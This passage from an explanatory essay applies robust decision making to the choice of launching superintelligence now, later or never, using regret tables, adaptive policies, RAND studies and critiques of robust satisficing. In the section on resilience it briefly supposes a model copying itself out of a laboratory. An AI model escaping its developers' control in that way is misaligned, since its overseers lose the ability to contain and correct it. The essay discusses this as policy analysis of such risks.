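| 5% | 0.01 | 1,330 | 1,050 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1,330 | 1,079 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1,330 | 1,099 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 700 | 606 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 700 | 899 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 700 | 1,095 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 70 | 162 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 70 | 718 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 70 | 1,092 | 40 |

In the middle row, for example, ten years of safety research cut the risk from 50 to about 18 per cent. An average person has a 78 per cent chance of living to see the launch, so the launch is worth an expected 0.78 × 0.82 × 1,400, or about 890 years. The wait adds about nine years of ordinary life.

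| Measure | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret, in years | 1,022 | 280 | 1,290 |
| Futures in which it is best | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Futures with at least 500 expected years | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Futures with at least 1,200 expected years | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting ten years looks like the robust choice on the first three measures. Launching now has its largest regret when the risk is 95 per cent and safety progress is fast, because a ten-year wait would have removed almost all the danger. The regret from waiting is largest when the risk is 5 per cent and progress is slow, because people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer.

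The next step is to describe the futures in which waiting does worse than launching now. These are the three with an initial risk of 5 per cent and the one with a 50 per cent risk and the slowest progress. On a finer grid, the boundary between the two policies depends on both the initial risk and the speed of progress, λ. Launching now is better if the initial risk is below about 22 per cent when λ is 0.5, 30 per cent when it is 0.1, and 73 per cent when it is 0.01. With thousands of futures and dozens of factors, nobody could find such a boundary by eye, so analysts use algorithms that search for a short description covering most of the futures where a policy fails and few of those where it succeeds.

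### Revising the policy

Waiting fails mainly when the initial risk is low, so the plan could be revised to launch at once if the risk proves to be 5 per cent and otherwise wait. Slow progress causes the remaining failure, so the plan could also include a review after two years, with an immediate launch if λ turns out to be only 0.01. The revised plan is worth 1,330 years in all three low-risk futures. With slow progress, it is worth 681 years at a 50 per cent initial risk and 94 years at 95 per cent. The revisions reduce the plan's largest regret, compared with the original policies, from 280 years to 68.

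This is an adaptive policy, which specifies what to do now, what to monitor, and how to respond to the findings. The large improvement depends on measuring the right things. If the developers mistake a 95 per cent risk for a 5 per cent one, they launch at once, and the regret can again reach 1,022 years. The review is also difficult. After two years, a 50 per cent risk would have fallen to 49 per cent with the slowest progress and 41 per cent with the middle speed, and it's hard to imagine a safety test that could reliably tell these apart.

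### What the grid leaves out

In the grid, the risk can only fall during a wait, but in S4 of the illustrative table, waiting raises the risk because a less careful developer launches first. The grid also leaves out the chance that a temporary delay becomes permanent or that ordinary medicine extends lives in the meantime. It also excludes future generations, outcomes worse than death, and any improvement in quality of life after a launch.

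It also tests only one length of wait. After adding a five-year wait, the largest regret is about 190 years for the five-year wait, still 280 for the ten-year wait, and 1,074 for launching now. Bostrom's tables give the best date for each combination of risk and safety progress, which is useful only to a planner who knows which combination is correct. A robustness analysis tests a single plan against every combination.

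### How far anyone has done this for AI

No one appears to have published a study that applies all these steps to AI policies such as Proceed, Delay and Forgo, though several people have proposed one.

Reddel's series of articles *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* is for AI governance researchers who want to use simulation models. Reddel suggests starting with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate decision-makers, here including AI companies, regulators, governments and the public, follow their own rules and respond to one another. The uncertain factors might include how suddenly AI capabilities improve, how much computing power advanced AI needs and how many secret laboratories exist. The policies would combine measures such as licences, audits, monitoring of the chip supply and funding for safety research. An algorithm would search for combinations that can't be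 improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and the analyst would then test these in tens of thousands of futures.

This is an outline of a model, and the hard choices have not yet been made. For example, one suggested goal is the pace of AI progress, but someone has to specify whether faster is better before the search can begin. Supporters of Proceed and Delay disagree largely about that question.

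An online proposal from 2026 recommends building shared software of this kind for think tanks, or a consultancy to adapt it for each of them. Its author had seen many AI forecasts and scenarios but no computational exploration of this sort. The proposal gives a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as an example of a problem with too many combinations to plan by hand, since the result could depend on whether the chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chip-making machines. The proposal also warns that if many think tanks test their plans on versions of the same model, they will all be unprepared for whatever the model omits, whereas plans made independently might fail in different ways.

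A model of AI's future would be harder to test than a model of the climate or a water supply. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) uses a study by Robalino and Lempert as its main example of the method. The study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together in 1,611 futures, and found that the combination was often better than the tax alone. The modellers kept only settings that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, but emissions by the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten between futures. Modellers of AI's future could not rule out bad settings in this way, because there is no record of past superintelligences to compare them with.

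RAND has continued to argue for the general approach. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions in a complex and fast-changing world can undermine trust in experts. He recommends that experts use several models, work with the people affected, and look for policies that still work when events surprise everyone.

Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, apply similar reasoning to AI but sort policies by argument instead of simulation. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, which the researchers checked and revised.) They think some investments, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination, are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an unexpected technical route. Other policies depend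 on the timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change, which makes sense only if it isn't.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that even the robust investments fail in some futures. If AI reaches human level within a few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the new institutions won't be ready in time. This would count as a serious vulnerability in a stress test, because governments also have the least time to improvise in these futures. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting early and prioritizing whatever people can do quickly.

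They also recommend reassessing plans when certain events occur, for example when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks or do more than half of AI research. But they warn against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing a dramatic change in policy, which is a problem for any adaptive plan.

### Resilience as a policy for many futures

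*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to the safety policies that AI companies publish. Under these policies, a company adds safeguards or withholds a model when tests show that the model has dangerous abilities. Mengesha thinks the policies include too little planning for what happens if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory without becoming much more powerful, and nobody would have agreed in advance who should do what.

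The paper proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the register could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

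It is hard to get anyone to pay for the ability to absorb a shock, because all of society benefits but the costs fall on the companies that slow down or keep spare capacity. Companies may also prefer vague plans because a precise commitment limits their freedom later. Mengesha hopes openness would help even without legal force, and cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough, partly because they couldn't count on each other to contribute.

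Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, which fits their demand for policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Better disease surveillance and safer computer networks benefit a country whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Resilience is therefore a strong candidate for a robust policy, and supporters of Proceed, Delay and Forgo could all agree to it.

But recovery from an existential catastrophe is impossible by definition, so resilience helps mainly by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into one. Suppose it turned one in ten of the catastrophes in the illustrative table into a setback worth 40 points. On valuation A, Proceed would rise from 60 to 61.6 and Delay from 67.5 to 68.5. Delay would stay ahead, and the worst outcome would still be 0. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most in expected-value calculations about existential risk,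 so resilience supplements a decision about when to build superintelligence but doesn't replace it.

### A rival to expected value, or a shortcut?

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice, in place of maximising expected value, when uncertainty is severe. Satisficing means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. A robust satisficer decides what is good enough and chooses the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

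Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, makes the more modest claim that robust decision making is a heuristic, a practical procedure that deliberately ignores some information. For example, London had to choose a flood wall height that would work until 2100, although climate models couldn't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead. Planners can compare different heights across many futures without claiming to redefine what makes a decision right. On this view, someone can believe that the right policy is the one with the highest expected value and still use a stress test because nobody can do the full calculation. Thorstad thinks the procedure suits institutions, which have time for long analysis, have to deliberate as a group, and must explain their decisions to others.

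A heuristic needs evidence that it works, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way, since the method is only a few decades old. They therefore look for reasons to accept robust satisficing in principle. The main one is that a policy that is best under the probabilities a planner favours may be terrible under others that fit the evidence equally well.

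They think E-admissibility and gamma-maximin have a related fault, because both can let a single admissible probability count for too much. Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better in between. Gamma-maximin ranks them equally, although the one that does better in between seems more robust.

Instead of settling for a policy that is good enough, planners could choose the one that is best in the largest number of futures, a rule that the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two approaches to voting systems. Under Starr's rule, each probability distribution counts as one vote for the policy that is best under it. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, with each distribution counting as a vote for every policy that is acceptable under it.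 They argue that approval voting is better because similar policies don't split the vote.

The nine futures illustrate the problem when each counts equally. Waiting ten years is best in five and launching now in four, so waiting wins under Starr's rule. Suppose a five-year wait is added to the list and is best in two of the five futures where the ten-year wait had been best. Launching now then wins because it is best in four futures, compared with three for the ten-year wait and two for the five-year wait, even though some delay is still best in five of the nine. With a threshold of 500 expected years, both waits are acceptable in eight futures and launching now in six, so adding the five-year wait does not put launching now ahead.

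Mogensen and Thorstad advise against defining "good enough" by regret, though RAND's analysts often do so. As with minimax regret, a policy's rating can depend on which other options are available. In the future with a 50 per cent risk and fast progress, adding the five-year wait to the list raises the regret of waiting ten years from zero to 94 years, although the ten-year wait is exactly as good as before.

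Robust satisficing can also approve a clearly worse policy if the threshold is low. With a threshold of 40 expected years, all three policies pass in all nine futures, even though launching now is better than never launching in every one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being robustly good enough could be a necessary but not sufficient condition for choosing a policy, so that a planner can still reject an option when another is clearly better.

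### How probabilities and values come back in

Counting futures gives each one the same weight. Mogensen and Thorstad note that a pioneering 1972 paper on robustness in planning acknowledged this openly. Its measure was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely, scoring acceptable outcomes 1 and unacceptable ones 0, and choosing the highest expected score. Robust satisficing is then a form of expected value with a very crude valuation. In the nine futures, it counts 606 years and 1,095 years as equally good because both are above 500.

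Planners who count probability distributions instead of futures have a similar difficulty. If they give equal weight to initial risks of 5, 50 and 95 per cent, they are in effect using the average, 50 per cent. One reply is that the evidence supports only the set of distributions as a whole, so none of them is the correct one and the weights don't express how likely each is to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work for distributions, but it doesn't fit how RAND's analysts write, since they often call the probabilities unknown, as if there were correct ones to find. The reply works even less well for futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

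The range of assumptions tested can therefore determine which policy looks best. If the analyst tests initial risks of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, launching now is best in all nine futures. With risks of 50, 80 and 95 per cent, waiting ten years is best in eight of the nine. An analyst who chooses between these ranges is judging how likely a high risk is.

Adding one possibility can have the same effect. Suppose each of the nine futures comes in two versions, one in which the ten-year delay ends on time and one in which it becomes permanent, so that waiting yields only 40 years. Waiting then reaches 500 years in eight of the 18 futures, compared with 12 for launching now. Its largest regret rises to 1,290 years, above the 1,022 for launching now, so both measures switch to favoring an immediate launch. But if the chance of a permanent delay is only one in 20, and the futures are otherwise equally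 likely, waiting still has the higher average, at 825 years compared with 700. A planner therefore needs some idea of how likely a permanent delay is to decide how much that danger matters.

Analysts can use the model to calculate the probability at which the best choice changes. If the three speeds of safety progress are equally likely and delays end on time, launching now has the higher expected value only when the planner's average estimate of the initial risk is below about 32 per cent. People who put the risk at 40 and 90 per cent can therefore agree to wait without settling their dispute, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent can see that they disagree with the others about whether the risk is above that threshold. RAND's terrorism study used the same method to test how far wrong an insurance analyst's estimate of the chance of a large attack would have to be to change the conclusion.

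The choice of threshold still depends on values. On valuation A, Forgo scores at least 40 points in all four futures of the illustrative table, while Proceed and Delay do so in two each. If the threshold rises to 50, Forgo fails in every future and the other two tie. Someone who finds a continued world acceptable will choose the lower threshold, while someone who sees it as a waste will choose the higher one. The count also ignores how likely the futures are, so the tie between Proceed and Delay hides the difference between a 0.60 and a 0.75 chance of success.

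The model also contains a value judgment. Never launching is worse than launching now in all nine futures because the model counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. If it counted consumption instead, using Jones's assumptions with θ at 2, never launching would score about 95 out of 100 in every future, while launching now would score 95 at the lowest initial risk, 50 at the middle one and 5 at the highest. Running the life-years model thousands more times would not reveal this. RAND's analysts recommend testing policies with several measures of value for this reason, but the people involved still have to choose the measures.
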